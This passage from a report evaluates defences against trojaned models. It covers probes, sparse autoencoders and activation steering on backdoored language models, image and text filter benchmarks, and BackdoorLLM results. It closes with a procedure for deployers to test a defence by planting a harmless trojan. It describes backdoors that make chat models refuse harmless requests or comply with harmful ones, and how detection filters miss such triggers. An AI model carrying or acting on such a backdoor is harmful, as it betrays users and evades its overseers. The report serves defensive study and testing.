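The correcting version did much better, but its attack success rate (ASR) of 7% may not be typical, since the ASR was between 18% and 29% in SRI's experiments with different reference pictures. Using reference pictures from another domain also lowered the accuracy of clean models from 97% to 91%. When the reference set contained triggered pictures, the ASR was 20% if SRI had already included some during PSMA's training and 26% if it had not.

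Pruning was a weak baseline because it left clean models with about half of their accuracy. The chapter also describes blurring, dropout and statistical filters from other teams but doesn't give their scores in this round. The results therefore show that PSMA beat pruning, but not that it beat simpler run-time methods.

### Probes built with the trigger in hand

Anthropic's probe, built without using the trigger, detected sleeper agents with an AUC of 0.993. TrojAI's test team tried the easier task of building a probe for a trigger they already knew.

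The team used 40 of the 209 language models they had trained for the April 2024 round. Each trojan had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. For each trojan, they ran prompts with and without the trigger and recorded the activations after every block of the model. They built each probe by subtracting one average of these activations from another, as Anthropic had done. One average covered prompts that produced the target response, and the other covered the rest.

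With the best layer for each trojan, the median AUC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935. (The match with Anthropic's figure is a coincidence.) The mean was lower because the trojans fell into two groups:

- If the target response came directly after the trigger in the training examples, the average AUC was 0.998.
- If it could come anywhere later in the text, the average AUC was 0.865.

A modest difference in AUC can mean a large difference in detection rate. If the scores for triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.998 catches about 96% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, while a probe with an AUC of 0.865 catches about 22%.

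The team cut off every triggered prompt right after the trigger and read the activations there. At that point, a model from the first group was about to produce its response, while one from the second group might not produce it for many words, which probably explains much of the gap. No other training setting was nearly as strongly linked to the AUC, and the share of poisoned data made almost no difference.

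A probe could also do well just by recognising a word in the trigger. To check this, the team built a second set of probes using clean prompts that ended with the trigger's last word. At the model's input, these probes did no better than guessing. They improved over the first few layers and levelled off at about the fourth. So the probes on deeper layers were detecting more than one word, although they may still have been recognising the whole phrase rather than the behaviour it caused.

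These results are best read as an upper limit, because a defender normally doesn't know the trigger, can't choose the best layer after seeing the test results, and doesn't know where in the prompt to look. Checking every token would solve the last problem but create many more chances for a false alarm.

### An inconclusive search for a trojan feature

The test team also tried sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. If one feature corresponded to the trojan, an operator could watch for it.

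The team trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers of a question-answering model. The trojan's trigger was the word "playfully". Many features made sense, such as one that responded to words for quantities and another that responded to music and other media.

To look for the trojan, the team recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or a city's name, in texts containing "playfully", texts containing the harmless word "talkative", and texts with neither. If the trojaned model had a trojan feature, "playfully" should have changed its active features more than it changed a clean model's, and "talkative" should not have.

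In several layers, "playfully" had the expected effect, but comparisons between harmless texts showed the same pattern, so the experiment gave no evidence that the autoencoders had found the trojan. Autoencoders may still be able to find it, and Reese and colleagues suggest giving them more information about the trojan during training.

### Switching a trojan off

If a direction in a model's activations reveals a trojan, a defender might also be able to use it to disable the trojan. In activation steering, the defender adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, hoping to push the model out of its triggered state.

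In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the trojans in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the models' activations along a chosen direction. A direction built from the six general questions that Anthropic had used for its probe worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the trojan across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't build it.

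This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a direction that is good for detecting a trojan can be useless for disabling it. Suppose two numbers in the activations both go from 0 to 1 when a trigger is present, but only the second affects the answer. A probe that reads the first number detects every trigger, but setting that number back to 0 doesn't change the answer. The steering results therefore don't show that Anthropic's probe would fail to detect the trojans in these 16 models.

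Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The language-model version of TrojAI's fidelity score has the same weakness because it relies on a multiple-choice test.

### Image defences, run again by other people

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) brings together 20 attacks and 32 defences in one software package and reports results for 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and setting. Six of the defences work at run time, including STRIP, which blends a live picture with clean ones. None of the five measures is a false positive rate, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing repairs than for choosing a filter.

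Its general findings still give reason for caution about a filter's score. Most defences handled the simple BadNets patch well, but most had difficulty with an attack almost as old, which blends a faint pattern into the whole picture. Results were also clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three simpler datasets.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 16 published defences against five attacks, on three datasets and four network designs. They weren't proposing a defence of their own, which makes this one of the more neutral comparisons. Two of the 16 are filters for a finished model:

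- Scale-Up multiplies the brightness of a picture's pixels and checks whether the label stays the same, on the theory that a trigger keeps working when the rest of the picture is distorted.
- BadExpert retrains a copy of the model until it has forgotten its normal task but still has the trojan. It then becomes suspicious of inputs on which the copy and the original agree.

On average, both filters preserved accuracy on clean pictures but left the attack success rate (ASR) high, though each may have worked in particular settings. On ImageNet, the largest of the three datasets, only a method for screening training data combined a low ASR with usable accuracy.

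Abad and colleagues also read 183 papers on trojan defences, and their findings help explain why published scores hold up badly. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small pictures, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Few papers reported running time, and most didn't discuss what the defence does to a clean model. A defence usually catches far less when the attacker has prepared for it, yet researchers had considered such an attacker for only about 58% of the proposed defences.

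### The same filters on other kinds of data

A filter that works on images may be useless on other kinds of data. *TimeGuard* (2026) applied STRIP and two other image filters, TeCo and IBD-PSC, to models that forecast series of numbers, such as traffic levels. TeCo corrupts the input in several ways and checks how consistently the prediction stays the same, while IBD-PSC scales some of the model's weights and makes a similar check.

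On one dataset, the three filters had AUCs between 0.36 and 0.56 over two attacks, roughly what guessing would give. On another, STRIP's AUC against one attack was 0.30, so triggered inputs usually looked less suspicious than clean ones. *TimeGuard* proposes a rival defence and tests these filters on a task far from the one they were built for, so the result is little evidence of how well STRIP works on road signs. But an operator who adapts a well-known filter to a new kind of model could easily end up with one that doesn't work.

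The comparison also reports running times, which are rare in this literature. Processing 200 inputs took 2.5 seconds without a defence, 10 with IBD-PSC, 38 with TeCo and 278 with STRIP. STRIP took about 111 times as long as using no defence, roughly as expected, since it runs the model about a hundred extra times per input.

*BadJudge* (2025) tested text filters on trojaned models that grade other models' answers. ONION, which looks for words that make a sentence improbable, raised many false alarms. BKI, which looks for words that cause a sudden change in the model's activations, missed triggers that were rare words or a style of writing. Missing the rare words is more surprising, because a rare word is about the simplest trigger a text filter could face.

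### Language models that write text

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) report the best independent result for a run-time defence. They used five poisoning attacks to plant trojans in a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Some trojans made the model refuse harmless requests, and others made it comply with harmful ones (jailbreaking). The table gives the average ASR over the five attacks.

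| Defence | Stage | Forced refusals | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% | 84% |
| CleanGen | Run time | 0.1% | 42% |
| Different settings for choosing each token | Run time | 18% | 84% |
| CROW | Build time | 5% | 86% |
| Pruning | Build time | 27% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning | Build time | 38% | 84% |
| Quantisation | Build time | 82% | 83% |

(The benchmark's own defence table gives 96% for jailbreaks without a defence. But its five figures are identical to those for an unrelated task, apparently through a copying error, so the 84% here comes from the main results.)

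CleanGen compares the suspect model with a second model while the suspect model writes its answer. If the suspect model is far more confident about a token than the second model is, CleanGen replaces the token. It nearly eliminated forced refusals for all five attacks. Two of the researchers behind the benchmark had helped to design CROW, so CleanGen's lead over CROW isn't due to researchers favouring their own method.

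CleanGen's 42% for jailbreaks is a better result than it looks, because the trojaned models complied with harmful requests about a third of the time even without a trigger. The trigger added roughly 50 percentage points to that rate without CleanGen, but only eight or nine with it, assuming that CleanGen leaves the untriggered rate unchanged. Most of the remaining 42% would then be compliance that happens even without the trigger.

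CleanGen needs a second model that doesn't share the trojan, and the comparison doesn't measure how often CleanGen spoils a clean answer. Li and colleagues report that perplexity hardly changed, but a fluent text can still contain a wrong number or file name. They also asked a language model to pick out triggered prompts, and it had trouble recognising the ones that caused refusals.

CleanGen held up across attacks but has no published false positive rate. Reports of low false positive rates come mainly from designers' own tests. *Watch the Weights* (2025), for example, reports that its activation monitor stops up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%. The 100% figure is the best case, and an operator also needs the worst-case catch rate.

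### Commercial products

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent test of a commercial run-time product on trojaned models. Buyers therefore have no neutral figure for how many trojans these products catch. A good score against prompt injection or jailbreaks can't substitute for one, because a trojan's trigger needn't look like an attack.

### A test the deployer can run

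A deployer can get a rough figure by planting a known trojan in a copy of the model. The procedure works for a commercial product as well as for a published method:

1. Copy the whole set-up to an isolated machine and train a harmless trojan into the copy. The target behaviour could be a fixed nonsense sentence. If possible, make several copies with different trojans, including one whose trigger is a topic and one that changes the content of the answer without producing a fixed sentence.
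2. Measure the attack success rate with the defence switched off.
3. Set the defence's threshold using clean requests only, then freeze all of its settings.
4. Switch the defence on, send the same triggered requests, and count how many still produce the target behaviour.
5. Send new clean requests to the original model with the defence on, and count how many it blocks or changes.
6. Send the triggered requests to the original model too. It doesn't have the planted trojan, so if the defence flags them just as often, it's reacting to odd wording and will probably miss a trigger that reads naturally.

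The second step keeps the tester from crediting the defence for attacks that would have failed anyway. Suppose a trojan works on 100 of 400 triggered requests without the defence and on 90 with it. The defence stopped only one in ten of the attacks that would have worked, although an attack success rate of 22.5% may look like decent protection. The tester should also judge what the model does instead of matching exact words. If the trojan is meant to make the model refuse, a refusal in different words is still a successful attack.

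If the defence corrects inputs or activations, the tester also needs to check the corrected answers. If the system now reads a triggered stop sign as a yield sign instead of the attacker's chosen label, the error no longer counts towards the ASR, but the answer is still wrong. BackdoorBench separately measures the share of triggered inputs that the system labels correctly.

*IDEA* (2026), which describes a detector for agents that operate a computer screen, offers a good model for the third step. Its designers kept two trojaned models out of all development work and ran the detector on them only after finalising the scoring formula and recording a hash of the code. A deployer can do something similar by having one person plant the trojans and another tune the defence.

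*IDEA* also shows why one false positive rate isn't enough. The designers aimed for 1% and measured 0.6 to 0.8% on average, but in the worst of their random samples the detector flagged 7 of 298 clean steps, or 2.3%. Screens from the same app resemble each other, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand unrelated screens. When the designers accounted for this by resampling whole apps, the plausible range for some kinds of trigger extended above 1%. For the same reason, a deployer should draw clean requests from many users and tasks.

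Since false alarms accumulate over an agent's steps, its deployer should also count how many clean tasks set off at least one.

The number of test requests needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. With 200 successful triggers and a catch rate of 90%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. If the defence blocks none of 3,000 varied clean requests, its true rate of blocking such requests is probably below 0.1%. The tester should also record the delay the defence adds, preferably under normal load.

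A poor result is more informative than a good one. If a filter misses a simple trojan that the deployer planted, the deployer has little reason to trust it against one that an attacker designed. A filter that catches the planted trojan may still miss others, particularly those introduced through pretraining or edited weights. The test also doesn't show whether the original model already has a trojan.

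A customer who rents a model usually can't train a copy of it, but can plant the trojan in a similar open model and use that to test any filter that sees only inputs and outputs. The results may not carry over exactly to the rented model. In either case, the tester should record the hash of every trojaned copy and delete the files afterwards, so that nobody deploys one by mistake.
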